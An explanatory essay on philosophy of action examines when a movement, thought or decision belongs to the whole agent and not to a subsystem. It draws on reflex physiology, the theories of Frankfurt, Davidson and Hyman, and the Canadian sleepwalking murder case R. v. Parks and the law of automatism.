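# When a decision belongs to the agent and not to a part of it: reflexes, involuntary acts and alien inner voices

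## What an agent does and what only happens in it

The philosophy of action is about the difference between what a person does and everything else that happens in and around the person's body. Most people make this distinction easily when they praise, blame or forgive someone. It is harder to make when the body or mind works partly on its own, as in a reflex, habit or compulsion. The same difficulty arises with other things that have parts and act as wholes, such as animals, companies and some computer systems.

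A woman stands in her kitchen reading a letter that offers her a job in another city. Over the next minute, her heart beats about seventy times. She blinks when steam from the kettle reaches her eyes. She hums a tune and doesn't notice until her brother asks what it is. When he mentions that he has already thought about the farewell party, she blurts out that he can't wait to be rid of her, and regrets it before she has finished the sentence. Then she puts the letter down, thinks about the salary and her father's health, and decides to refuse the job.

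The choice is certainly something she did, while the heartbeat certainly only happened in her. The blink, the tune and the remark are harder to classify, and people who agree about the choice and the heartbeat often disagree about these three.

### Two contrasts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the problem of action as explaining the contrast between "what an agent does and what merely happens to him". He then restated it as a contrast between the movements an agent makes and those that occur without his making them. Bianchi (2025), in *On Action and Integration*, points out that these are two different problems.

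When a drop of acid burns a man's skin, or someone pushes him, the event happens to him, because he undergoes a change that something else causes. When his bone marrow makes blood cells, nothing is acting on him. The event happens in him, because a part of him makes the cells and he as a whole does not. Bianchi takes the terms for this distinction from the philosopher John Hyman. Passivity is the converse of activity and means undergoing a change, while inactivity is the absence of activity. The man is passive with respect to the burn and inactive with respect to the blood cells.

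The two contrasts need different tests. We can separate doing from undergoing by asking what caused a change and what it happened to. That test doesn't help with the woman's heartbeat, because the cause is inside her. We have to ask whether the cause was the woman or only her heart. Most of the disputed cases are like this, because reflexes, tics and cravings all have their immediate source within the person.

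Some events are both something an agent does and something that happens in it. If the brother's remark about the party upsets her, becoming upset is something she undergoes, and Bianchi treats such cases as plain examples of passivity. But she also contributes a good deal to it, because she has to hear and interpret the words before they can hurt her.

### Agents, actions and decisions

Hyman uses "agent" for anything with the power to bring about some kind of change, and defines an action as the causing of a change by an agent. In this sense, cyanide is a toxic agent and a virus is an infectious agent. Hearts and marrow cells therefore act too, and we still have to explain which actions belong to the whole human being. The more common usage is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and philosophers have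 usually taken acting to mean acting intentionally.

In questions of credit and blame, an agent is the whole person, animal, organisation or artificial system to which we can credit an action. A subsystem is a part of an agent that produces changes of its own, such as a circuit in the spinal cord or a region of the brain. Attribution means crediting an action to the agent as a whole, and not only to a subsystem or an outside cause. Hyman gives the example of a university, which has the power to award degrees. None of its exam boards, offices or professors has this power separately, though the university can exercise it only through them.

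In the 1950s and 1960s, Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson established what philosophers now call the standard conception of action. On this view, an event is an action of the whole agent if it is an intentional action or derives from one. Suppose a man turns on a light and so alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. Alerting the burglar is something he does, though unintentionally, because it is the same event as turning on the light, under another description (or, in a variant of the view, because his intentional act generated it).

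Hyman thinks this leaves out too much. He counts ducking to avoid a blow, talking in one's sleep, shrugging, and laughing with pleasure as things a person does, whether or not they involve any intention. The woman's humming would fit easily on his list, but a defender of the standard conception has to find some description under which she meant to do it, or else treat it as a routine that serves something she did mean to do. The appeal to routine works well for the small automatic movements of driving a car, but less well for humming over a letter.

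A movement can be caused by a person's own wishes without being something the person does. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The thought of letting go unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His wish caused the movement that would satisfy it, but he did not let go of the rope; his hand slipped. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Those who explain action by its mental causes have to add that the causes must operate "in the right way", and they have offered several competing accounts of what that means.

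To decide is to form an intention that settles a practical question. Deciding seems to be the clearest example of something an agent does, but it raises a puzzle. If a woman intentionally decides to refuse a job, it seems she must already have intended to decide to refuse it, and so had made up her mind before she decided. Alfred Mele answers that she starts with a more general intention to settle the question one way or the other. She then makes a decision intentionally, although she had no earlier intention to reach that particular decision. Pamela Hieronymi instead holds that settling a question is itself a form of agency, in which control consists in forming and revising one's view of things. This differs from the voluntary control that people have over their arms and legs.

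### Explaining a person and explaining a mechanism

We could explain a woman's refusal of a job by saying that her father is ill and she wants to be near him, or by describing the brain processes that kept the relevant facts available while she weighed them. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explanations at the personal level, which concern people, their sensations and what they do, from explanations at the subpersonal level, which concern their brains and the events in their nervous systems. In his example of pain, once we have said that someone is in pain, that she knows where it hurts and that this is why she reacted, we have said all we can at the personal level. To explain more, we have to change the subject from the person to her nerves and brain.

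Cognitive scientists often describe parts of a person in words normally used for the whole person. Drayson (2024), in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction*, compares the statement that a person recognises a famous painting with the statement that the fusiform gyrus, a region of the brain, recognises faces. She also cites a well-known model of working memory from 1974, in which one component rehearses speech-like sounds, a second handles visual and spatial information, and a third coordinates the other two. The woman in the kitchen is worried about her father, but none of these components is worried about him.

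Critics have called this way of talking a fallacy, because what is true of a whole need not be true of its parts. Water is wet, for example, but the hydrogen atoms in it are not. They have also objected that explaining an intelligent agent by smaller intelligent agents inside it leads to an endless regress. Drayson's earlier survey, *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, sets out Dennett's replies. He held that the parts behave enough like persons for the borrowed words to be useful, and that the regress stops if each team of parts is less intelligent than the thing it explains, until no mental words are needed at the lowest level.

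Philosophers also disagree about how to understand Dennett's distinction. Drayson reads it as marking whether a psychological explanation applies to the whole person or to the person's parts. Hornsby (2000) had already argued, in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, that the difference between wholes and parts is not enough to explain the distinction. A mass of gas also has parts, and physicists explain its pressure by the motion of its molecules, but neither level of that explanation concerns persons. For Hornsby, personal-level explanations are distinctive because they can make sense of what someone does by citing her reasons, which no description of her nervous system can do.

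On either reading, the distinction separates kinds of explanation, not kinds of event. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) likewise applies it to representations and not to things in the world. Finding a brain mechanism behind a movement therefore does not show that the person didn't make it, because even the most careful choice has a brain mechanism behind it too. The heartbeat is different because it has no personal explanation, since nothing the woman wants or believes explains why her heart beats.

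Drayson gives two reasons to doubt that a mental process belongs to a person only when she is aware of it. People believe that oranges are not green without ever having considered the matter, and English speakers say "cute old purple house" and never "purple old cute house" without knowing that they follow a rule. We naturally credit the person with the belief or the skill in both cases. If this is right, the woman's failure to notice her humming doesn't by itself show that the humming was not hers.

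### Did she do it, did it feel that way, and must she answer for it?

The question so far has been whether the agent did something. This is separate from whether it felt like the agent's doing and whether anyone may hold the agent to account for it. The three questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ.

Psychologists and philosophers distinguish the sense of agency from the sense of ownership. The sense of agency is the experience of being the one who produces an action or a thought. The sense of ownership is the experience that a body part or a thought is one's own, whoever produced the movement or the thought. The two normally occur together, but when a nurse lifts a patient's arm to wash it, the patient feels that the arm is his and that he is not the one moving it. Some critics deny that the sense of ownership is a distinct experience, and would reduce it to something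 else or drop it. *Self-defense* (Gallagher, 2017) defends it against them.

The sense of agency can mislead in both directions. A man who presses a button in a lift just as a timer closes the doors may well feel that he closed them. The humming woman, if humming was her act, had no feeling of doing it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites more serious cases, in which people with certain injuries to the frontal lobes experience their own movements towards nearby objects as involuntary. The psychologist Daniel Wegner collected many such mismatches and concluded that conscious intentions precede our actions without causing them. His critics answer that the feeling can sometimes be wrong even if intentions usually cause the intended actions.

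Discussions of holding someone to account usually start from Gary Watson's 1996 distinction between attributability and accountability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry describes in detail. Conduct is attributable to a person, in Watson's sense, when it comes from her values and so shows what she stands for, which takes more than merely having done it. Accountability involves other people, who make demands on her and may respond harshly if she fails to meet them. Because harsh treatment can be unfair, accountability may require conditions that attributability does not. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) describes the difference as one between being responsible and holding responsible.

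Susan Wolf's story of JoJo shows why someone might distinguish between conduct that expresses an agent's values and conduct the agent is responsible for. JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, grows up to be a sadistic tyrant like his father. He tortures his subjects, wants to torture them, and is content to have that desire. His cruelty expresses his values as fully as anyone's conduct could. But his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong, and Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible. Philosophers known as attributionists reject this distinction. They hold that if the cruelty reflects JoJo's judgments, that is enough to blame him, however he came by them.

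A person can also be accountable for something without having acted. A guest who sneezes and knocks a glass off the table may not have performed any action, but many hosts would still think it decent of him to offer to replace it.

### Five candidate conditions

Philosophers have repeatedly proposed five conditions that might make an action, a desire or a thought the agent's own, and so more than something that occurs in the agent. This section calls such actions, desires and thoughts "owned". Being owned differs from the sense of ownership, which is a feeling.

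- Guidance is the agent's ongoing control of a movement, which shows in a readiness to correct the movement if it goes wrong. A waiter with a full tray tilts it back the moment the glasses begin to slide.
- Integration is the working together of an agent's subsystems in the service of the whole. A woman crossing a busy road uses her eyes, her memory of how fast cars travel and the muscles of her legs to get herself safely to the other side.
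- Responsiveness to reasons is the capacity to notice reasons for and against an action and to act differently because of them. A man on his way to the bakery turns round when a neighbour tells him it is shut.
- Endorsement is the agent's approval or acceptance of a desire, thought or action as its own, which Frankfurt discussed under the name of identification and which some philosophers allow to come after the event. A student who would rather be at the beach is nevertheless glad to be someone who wants to finish her essay.
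- The sense of agency, as above, is the experience of being the one who acts. A child who flicks a switch on and off enjoys the feeling that she is making the light change.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who wrote the most influential account of responsiveness to reasons, call what they require "guidance control". The term can mislead, because their test is whether the process behind an action could have responded to reasons for acting otherwise. It therefore belongs with the third condition, not the first.

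The remark the woman blurted out gets a mixed result. It took hearing, memory and a fair knowledge of her brother together, though it isn't obvious that they served her aims. She might have held it back if her father had been in the room, which would be some evidence that it was responsive to reasons. She didn't manage to correct it in time, and she disowned it almost at once. She would have to say whether it felt like something she was doing, and people in that position often say that the words just came out.

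## Reflexes: the knee jerk and the spider's walk

When a doctor taps a patient just below the kneecap and her lower leg swings up, almost nobody thinks that she has kicked. Criminal lawyers do not count a reflex as a defendant's act either. An account of action therefore has to exclude the knee jerk, but it is difficult to do so without also excluding ducking, catching one's balance and other quick movements that people usually count as their own.

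### From the tap to the kick

The tap pulls on the tendon, which stretches the quadriceps, the large muscle at the front of the thigh. Sensors in the muscle, called muscle spindles, respond by sending impulses along sensory nerves to the spinal cord. Some of these fibres connect directly with the motor neurons of the same muscle, so the signal crosses only one junction between nerve cells before it returns and makes the quadriceps contract. Other branches act through intermediate cells that inhibit the motor neurons of the hamstring, which would otherwise pull the other way. The circuit lies wholly within the spinal cord and, as the University of Oregon's *Chapter 10 Motor System* explains, needs no input from the brain.

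Khatun, Kristinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing neuromuscular system via patellar tendon reflex analysis using EMG*, timed the reflex in forty healthy people, whom they blindfolded so that nobody could anticipate the hammer. Muscle activity began on average 17.7 milliseconds after the tap in participants under thirty and 20.9 milliseconds in those over fifty. The leg itself starts to move later, after about 50 milliseconds in the 25 healthy volunteers whom Gürbüz, Bilgin and colleagues (2015) tested for *Biceps femoris late latency responses and the "notching sign" in spasticity*. It took about 317 milliseconds to reach the top of a swing of about 18 degrees.

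By comparison, *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions* (Shemmell, 2015) reports that the fastest voluntary muscle response starts 90 to 100 milliseconds after a signal. The patient's leg is therefore already moving before she could begin to respond. On these figures, though, she still has about a quarter of a second before the swing ends to stiffen the leg or turn the movement into a deliberate kick.

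She can also strengthen the reflex by clenching her teeth, locking her fingers together and pulling. Doctors may ask for this, the Jendrassik manoeuvre, when the response is weak. Students who tried it for *A biomedical Engineering Laboratory module for exploring involuntary muscle reflexes using Electromyography* recorded a significantly larger response in the muscle. Yet we wouldn't say that a patient who pulls on her fingers has kicked harder.

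### Between reflex and choice

A tendon tap is brief. When something keeps pushing a limb, a further burst of muscle activity follows the spinal one. Kurtzer (2015), in *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways*, distinguishes the short-latency reflex, which comes 20 to 45 milliseconds after the arm is suddenly displaced, from the long-latency reflex, which comes at about 50 to 100 milliseconds. The knee jerk is a short-latency reflex. The long-latency reflex involves the brain, including the motor cortex, as well as the spinal cord.

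The difference shows when experimenters twist someone's forearm so that the palm turns down. This stretches the biceps, a muscle that bends the elbow and turns the palm up, but not the neighbouring brachialis, which only bends the elbow. The short-latency reflex appears in the biceps alone. In the long-latency period the biceps contracts and the brachialis relaxes, which keeps the elbow from bending too far while the biceps turns the hand back. The spinal reflex depends on the stretch of a single muscle, whereas the slower one is adjusted to the mechanics of the whole arm.

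The long-latency reflex also depends on what the person is trying to do. In the 1950s the physiologist P. H. Hammond pulled on people's arms and found that the response in the biceps after 50 to 60 milliseconds depended on whether they intended to resist the pull or go along with it. In *Effects of Perturbation Velocity, Direction, Background Muscle Activation, and Task Instruction* (2021), Weinman, Arfa-Fatollahkhani and colleagues used a robot to turn the wrists of thirteen people. When the robot stretched a wrist muscle that was already working, the long-latency response was larger after an instruction to keep up the force than after an instruction to yield. The instruction made no such difference when the muscle was slack or when the movement shortened it. But people can't switch the response off by trying to yield, and Kurtzer calls it "neither strictly automatic nor strictly voluntary".

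Kurtzer also held that the short-latency reflex does not change with a person's intentions. Rohlén, Torell and Dimitriou (2025), in *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses*, give some reason to doubt this. Their participants held a robot's handle, saw which of two targets they would have to reach for, and waited between a quarter and half a second. The robot then jerked the hand before they could move. The researchers compared how a shoulder muscle responded when the coming reach would lengthen it and when the reach would shorten it. The long-latency responses differed after 250 milliseconds of preparation. In two of the muscles, the short-latency responses also differed, after 300 or 350 milliseconds. The study tested sixteen people, and shoulders rather than knees, but it suggests that a plan can alter a spinal reflex before the person starts to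 act on it.

Physiologists disagree about what produces these in-between responses. Weinman and colleagues cite evidence that an automatic response and a task-dependent one overlap in time and add together. If so, no single process has to be half voluntary. A startling sound can also release a planned movement sooner than the person could normally have begun it. *Planning of Ballistic Movement following Stroke* reports that when healthy people prepared to straighten an arm on a signal, their triceps became active after 141 milliseconds on average if the signal was ordinary and after 90 if it was startling. Shemmell suspects that attempts to separate voluntary from involuntary responses "may be futile". Whether or not that is right, we can't settle whose movement it was by timing it or by finding out whether the brain took part.

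### Davidson's theory and the climber

Donald Davidson looked to the cause of the movement for the difference. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he argued that when someone acts for a reason, a desire and a belief justify the action from her point of view and also cause it. Suppose a man goes to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. He may also want to avoid someone in the living room. Either desire would make sense of his going, but on Davidson's account, he acted on the one that caused him to go.

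The knee jerk is an easy case for this theory. The patient may want her leg to swing up, because she hopes the doctor will find her healthy, but her hope doesn't cause the swing. If she taps her own knee with the hammer, she has made her leg jerk, because the jerk follows from something she did intentionally, but she still hasn't kicked.

A much harder case for Davidson is the climber who wants to be rid of the man he is holding on a rope, and is so unnerved by this wish that he loosens his grip. His desire, and his belief that loosening his grip would satisfy it, justify letting go and also cause his hand to open. This meets the theory's conditions for an action, yet the opening of his hand isn't his action. Davidson himself said he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action.

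One might require that the desire cause the movement without any detour through nervousness. But every action involves a chain of events in the nerves and muscles, so we would need to know which links count as a detour. A more promising repair is to require that a mental state go on steering the movement after it has started. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, many philosophers now separate intentions from desires and beliefs, and hold that an intention guides an action as well as starting it. The climber's wish doesn't steer anything. If his fingers had happened to catch on the rope, it would not have worked them free. (David Velleman has a different complaint, that causal theories leave the agent out even when nothing goes wrong.)

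### Frankfurt's driver and Frankfurt's spider

Harry Frankfurt drew a more radical conclusion in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He argued that whatever kind of cause a theory requires, we can imagine it producing something that is "manifestly not an action but a mere bodily movement". He thought that we should tell whether a movement is an action by looking at the person's relation to it while it is happening, because its history cannot settle the question.

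Frankfurt considers behaviour purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that make up for interference, provided that whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. A door that a gust of wind blows open and then slams shut does not meet this condition, because the same gust explains both movements. A purposive movement is an action only if the agent guides it. Carter, in an essay on Frankfurt, repeats his example of a pupil that widens as the light fades. The widening is purposive, but the person does not guide it.

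A person can guide a movement without causing it. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the brake or turns the wheel. He is still in control of the car because he is ready to step in if something goes wrong.

Frankfurt then compares a spider that walks by moving its legs with one whose legs a boy moves in exactly the same way by pulling strings tied to them. The first spider makes the movements, while the second spider's movements merely happen to it. Frankfurt sees the same contrast between a person raising an arm and someone else lifting it. Since a spider doesn't reflect on reasons, he concludes that we can't explain the contrast in general by appeal to reasons, or to anything else that only people have.

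The argument assumes that spiders have no beliefs, desires or intentions of the kind Davidson's theory requires. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* questions this assumption and points students to a review of spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. Davidson could not have replied that spiders have such attitudes, because he held that only creatures with language have them. A follower of Davidson could instead limit the theory to intentional action and allow that spiders act in some simpler way, but then the theory would no longer explain the contrast Frankfurt started from.

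In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) urges philosophers to stop trying to rescue causal theories and to build on the idea that control is what makes something an action. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds existing versions of this view problematic and recommends a different claim of Frankfurt's, that actions and mere movements are inherently different.

The Kohnstamm phenomenon, which *Experimental investigations of control principles of involuntary movement* reviews, shows one problem with Frankfurt's test. If a man presses the back of his hand hard against a wall for a minute, then steps away and relaxes, his arm floats upwards. People can stop the arm if they want to. When asked to bring it down and keep it down, participants did so without using the muscle that would normally pull it down, and after one to three seconds the arm rose again. A man who is content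 to let his arm rise but ready to stop it is much like the coasting driver. By Frankfurt's test he seems to be guiding the movement, though it feels to him as if the arm is going up by itself. We could say that he lets his arm rise rather than raising it, just as the driver lets the car roll. But then readiness to step in shows only that someone permits a movement, which is less than Frankfurt wanted.

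Frankfurt's account also needs a way to tell the agent's guidance from guidance by some mechanism inside the agent. The long-latency reflex, for example, corrects the position of a person's arm after a push. Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour doesn't settle whether the person or a part of her nervous system makes the correction, because it applies equally to walking and to changes in pupil size.

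### Integration, with and without an executive

John Hyman's answer concerns how the parts work together. He calls a human being a colony of cells with different functions, and thinks that a person's agency is the collective agency of these parts. To spin a web or kill its prey, a spider has to respond to its surroundings, often to a moving target, so its sensory and motor systems must work together. Hyman suggests crediting the resulting movements to the spider as a whole. For human beings, he replaces the sensory system with the cognitive system to include our intellectual and emotional lives. On his view, an action is a person's own when her motor and cognitive systems produce it together and their cooperation has the function of serving the ends of the whole organism. *On Action and Integration* calls this principle Integration.

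The principle has the advantage that it doesn't mention intention, so Hyman can say that a person ducks, pouts or has a verbal tic without identifying anything she meant to do. It also explains why the patient doesn't kick, since a signal that goes only to her spinal cord and back moves her leg.

But a woman who multiplies 17 by 6 in her head has surely done something, and it isn't clear that her motor system has to help. There is some evidence that it might: when people imagine speaking, their speech muscles contract slightly, and patients with Parkinson's disease are slow at imagining movements as well as at making them. Bianchi replies that such activity may be a by-product of thinking. The experiments also mostly concern thoughts about movements and tools, and no muscle seems to be involved in thinking about justice. Besides, we can easily imagine someone who is completely paralysed and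 still does sums.

If Hyman dropped the motor system from the requirement for mental actions, too much would count as mental action. When someone looks at a red ball, her cognitive system combines its colour and shape into a single image without her doing anything. Bianchi finds a similar fault in the original principle. When a man sees a snake, he is suddenly afraid, and his body gets ready to fight or run. Cognitive and motor processes cooperate in this for the good of the whole organism, but he doesn't make himself afraid.

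The snake case is a counterexample only if cooperation between the systems is enough to make something a person's action. Bianchi first states the principle with "only when", which makes cooperation a necessary condition, but later treats it as sufficient. Hyman could keep the necessary condition and say that fear fails some other test, but he would then have to say what that test is.

Bianchi instead proposes Executive Integration, the view that an action belongs to the whole human being when it results from her executive system integrating her other subsystems. The executive system is a set of processes, many of them unconscious, that control other processes in the mind and body. Psychologists usually group its operations into three functions. Working memory brings information to mind and keeps it available during a task. Inhibition suppresses distractions, unwanted thoughts and responses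 that would get in the way. Cognitive flexibility activates the abilities that a task needs and switches between goals.

Bianchi borrows the philosopher Denis Buehler's example of someone scanning the trees for a robin. Working memory keeps the image of a robin active, inhibition screens out noises and other movements, and flexibility brings in the relevant memories and the ability to shift the eyes. Executive Integration covers both this search, which involves the eye muscles, and the multiplication, which doesn't have to involve any muscles.

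Applied to the disputed cases, the two principles give these results:

| Case | Integration | Executive Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Knee jerk | Not the person's | Not the person's |
| Ducking from a blow | The person's | The person's in a boxing match, doubtful in a sudden surprise |
| Fear at a snake | The person's, if cooperation is enough | Not the person's |
| Mental arithmetic | Not the person's, unless the motor system must take part | The person's |
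| Talking in one's sleep | The person's | Depends on whether the executive system is at work |

### Too strict, or intention under another name?

Bianchi's case for including ducking relies on the example of a boxer. The boxer is watching his opponent, ignoring the crowd and suppressing the urge to shut his eyes, so his executive system is clearly active when he ducks. But a woman walking past a playground might duck when she catches sight of a football just before it reaches her head. She isn't keeping anything relevant in mind and has no distractions to suppress. Her ducking may owe more to the startle reflex, which runs through the brainstem and reliably involves the muscles around the eyes and in the neck. Hyman wanted to credit her with ducking, and most people probably would too, but Executive Integration may rule this out.

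Expressions of emotion raise a similar doubt. Bianchi argues that jumping for joy is a person's action because the executive system selects the movements and keeps unwanted thoughts out of the way. By that reasoning, jumping back from a snake seems to be an action too, even if the fear itself is not. But if we require clear signs of executive control, we may have to deny that a smile is someone's action when it appears before she knows she is smiling.

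Frankfurt's spider was an easy case for Hyman, but the new principle also can't explain it unless spiders have an executive system or something that works like one. Bianchi cites evidence that crocodilians and some birds have one, and accepts that agents without one need a different account.

The other worry is that "executive system" is just another name for intention. Bianchi replies that many executive processes are unconscious, and that a process can control others without being an intention. Hyman also argues that even if every human action turned out to be selfish, selfishness wouldn't be what made it an action. The same could be true of intention, even if an intention lay behind everything we do.

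These replies show that the two ideas are distinct, but they are hard to separate in practice. Setting a goal, keeping it in mind and steering behaviour towards it is very close to what many causal theorists now mean by having an intention. The two ideas differ most clearly when someone ducks suddenly or smiles spontaneously without intending to, but those are the cases in which the executive system's contribution is least certain.

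The experiments on stretch reflexes suggest a looser reading, on which the executive system sets the task beforehand and faster circuits carry it out. Someone who has agreed to resist a push keeps the instruction in mind, and her long-latency reflex changes accordingly. Bianchi says something similar about skilled and habitual movements, in which executive and automatic processes work closely together. On this reading, resisting the push would count as the person's own action, although her muscles respond before she could have decided how to react to it. But we would then have to say how much the executive system must contribute, since preparing to reach for a target can apparently alter even a spinal reflex, and few people would call that reflex an action.

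Bianchi leaves sleep-talking undecided because it is an empirical question whether the executive system still operates during sleep.

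## Acting while asleep: the case of Kenneth Parks

Canadian courts had to decide whether Kenneth Parks was really the one acting when he killed someone, apparently while asleep. A similar question arises when a man talks in his sleep, though the answer may not matter much in that case.

According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992), Kenneth Parks, who was 23, drove 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents in the early hours of 24 May 1987, while they were asleep in bed. He killed his mother-in-law, Barbara Ann Woods, with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law, Denis Woods. He then drove to a nearby police station and said that he had just killed two people and that it was all his fault. At his trial for murder and attempted murder, he said he had been sleepwalking during the attack.

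In *Sleepwalking as Non-Insane Automatism*, Edwardh (2004), one of his lawyers, recounts that Parks fell asleep in front of the television between one and two o'clock. He later got up, put on his shoes and jacket and went out, leaving the front door open, which he never normally did. He drove most of the way on a motorway and let himself into the house with his own key. By the time he reached the police station at 4:45, he had cuts on his hands that had severed the tendons. In hospital he asked, "How could I drive there and not know?"

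Parks had been under great strain. He had lost money betting on horses, stolen about $30,000 from his employer and lost his job. But his parents-in-law knew about this and supported him, and his mother-in-law called him the "gentle giant". They were expecting him for supper that day to talk about his problems. Several of his relatives walked or talked in their sleep.

### What the doctors told the jury

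The defence called five doctors, including a specialist in sleep disorders, Roger Broughton. All five concluded that Parks had been sleepwalking and had no mental illness. They agreed that a sleepwalker cannot think, reflect or act voluntarily. The jury heard that there was no evidence that anyone could form a plan while awake and carry it out asleep. Between 2 and 2.5 per cent of normal adults had sleepwalked at least once, but sleepwalkers were rarely violent, and Broughton had dealt with only five or six aggressive cases at his sleep laboratory.

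Frank Ervin, a neurologist and psychiatrist, testified that in deep sleep the cortex is "effectively in coma", while older structures beneath it can still move the body and respond to things more or less by reflex. The prosecution had its own experts in the courtroom but chose not to call them, so the jury heard nothing to contradict this account. The jury acquitted Parks of murder, and the judge then acquitted him of attempted murder.

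Ervin's description was probably too simple. Sleep researchers now generally regard sleepwalking as a mixed state, in which some parts of the cortex are awake while others remain in deep sleep. Many adult sleepwalkers also say that they experienced something during an episode and had a reason for what they did, such as escaping danger. These reports may be unreliable, because someone who wakes up in a strange place may invent a reason for being there. But the reports make it harder to assume that nothing is going on in a sleepwalker's mind.

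Parks's words are hard to interpret. In hospital he mumbled that he'd had a dream, that he'd had a knife in his hand and that he was killing them. Edwardh writes that Parks had no memory of having a dream, but thought at the time that he might be in one. He may have experienced some of the attack, or only its last moments as he woke up, or he may have worked out what had happened from what he saw.

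### Why an involuntary act is no crime

A crime normally requires both a guilty act and a guilty mind. Justice La Forest, who wrote one of the two main opinions in the Supreme Court, explained that sleepwalking first raises a doubt about the act, because only a voluntary act can be criminal. Lawyers call unconscious, involuntary behaviour automatism. Someone who pleads automatism is saying that the prosecution hasn't proved that he acted in the sense that matters to criminal law. Lawyers often call this plea a defence, but it isn't an excuse for something he did.

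The English judge Lord Denning defined an involuntary act, in words that courts still quote, as one done "by the muscles without any control by the mind", such as a spasm or a reflex, or one done by a person who isn't conscious of what he is doing, for example because he is concussed or sleepwalking. These two kinds of act are very different. Unlike a patient whose knee jerks, Parks used his eyes, his memory of the route and coordinated movements of his hands and feet. If something were a person's action whenever his subsystems worked together to produce it, Parks's driving would count as his action.

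Denning's definition comes from a court case, but legislatures have also had to decide which movements to exclude. In 1962, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Model Penal Code as a model for state legislatures in the United States. Section 2.01 lists four kinds of behaviour that are not voluntary acts:

- reflexes and convulsions;
- bodily movements during unconsciousness or sleep;
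- conduct during hypnosis, or as a result of hypnotic suggestion;
- any other bodily movement that is not a product of the person's effort or determination, whether conscious or habitual.

The last item on the list comes closest to a general principle. Because it includes habitual effort, a court can treat changing gear without thinking as a voluntary act. The item on sleep depends only on the person's state, so a court doesn't have to ask how well a sleepwalker steered. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it doesn't explain why a practised movement should be a person's own when he is awake but not when he is asleep.

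### Sorting the causes

Whether Parks could go free also depended on why he had acted involuntarily. If the cause was a "disease of the mind" in the legal sense, lawyers called it insane automatism, and the right verdict was not guilty by reason of insanity, which at the time meant indefinite detention. Any other cause made it non-insane automatism, which entitled the accused to a full acquittal.

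When *Parks* was decided, an accused who said he had acted while asleep first had to produce some evidence of his condition beyond his own claim. The judge then decided whether the condition was a disease of the mind. Doctors' opinions were important but couldn't settle this, because "disease of the mind" is a legal term, not a medical one. If the judge decided that the condition was not a disease of the mind, the jury considered whether the accused had really been in that condition, and the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had acted voluntarily. A prosecutor who wanted an insanity verdict instead had to prove the disease.

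Judges had two tests for a disease of the mind. The first was whether the cause was internal, meaning it lay in the accused's own physical or psychological make-up and not in an outside event such as a blow to the head. This can produce odd results, as Grant and Spitz (1993) show with diabetes in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking*. The courts treat the cause as external if a man's blood sugar falls too low because he has taken insulin and not eaten, but as internal if it rises too high because of the diabetes itself. The second test, also from Denning, was whether the accused was a continuing danger. He thought any mental disorder that had led to violence and was likely to recur should count as a disease of the mind.

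Neither test was conclusive in Parks's case. The prosecution argued that the causes were all internal: an inherited tendency and ordinary stresses such as lack of sleep, exercise and worry. La Forest answered that a sleeping man can't use his conscious mind to cope with ordinary stresses, so they might affect him as concussion affects someone who is awake. As for the danger, Broughton knew of no violent sleepwalker who had been violent again. La Forest thought this made a finding of insanity less likely but didn't rule it out. He wasn't worried that defendants could easily fake sleepwalking or would flood the courts with such claims. Since the prosecution hadn't proved a disease of the mind, the acquittal stood.

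All the judges agreed on this, but Chief Justice Lamer and one colleague wanted to send the case back to the trial judge to consider placing conditions on Parks to protect the public. Grant and Spitz find this proposal hard to reconcile with Lamer's reasons for the acquittal, since he had relied on evidence that Parks was very unlikely to be violent again.

An English court had already reached the opposite result in a similar case. A man named Burgess fell asleep while watching a video with a friend, and she woke to find him hitting her on the head with the video recorder. One of the defence doctors described his sleepwalking as an abnormality of brain function that might recur, and the court treated it as a disease of the mind.

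Grant and Spitz are particularly critical of the reasoning about causes in *Parks*. Lamer accepted a lower court's view that sleep, which is natural, had impaired Parks's mind and that sleepwalking had not. But sleep comes before every episode of sleepwalking, so it is hard to see when sleepwalking could ever count as the cause. They also argue that the court should have asked whether Parks's reaction to sleep was abnormal, since people don't normally respond to sleep by driving across a city and killing someone. They add that the court should have considered whether Parks was likely to sleepwalk again, and not only whether he was likely to be violent again, because even the first attack had been extremely improbable.

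They also make a more basic objection. Parks went to a particular house and attacked two people he knew, rather than striking out at random, and the judges never asked what had directed him there if his mind had not. This casts doubt on whether he was an automaton at all. It doesn't show that he chose to go, though, because he could have followed a familiar route there without choosing to.

Later courts have made it much harder for a sleepwalker to obtain a full acquittal. In *R. v. Stone (B.T.)* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a man who had stabbed his wife 47 times after she insulted him. It held that the condition he claimed was a disease of the mind, and it required defendants to prove that they had acted involuntarily. In *R. v. Luedecke (J.)* (2008), the Ontario Court of Appeal applied the new approach to a man who had sex with a woman without her consent and said that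 he had been asleep. Judges now had to presume that a disease of the mind had caused the automatism, and to ask whether its trigger was likely to recur. The court set aside his acquittal and ordered a new trial to decide only whether he should be acquitted or found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder.

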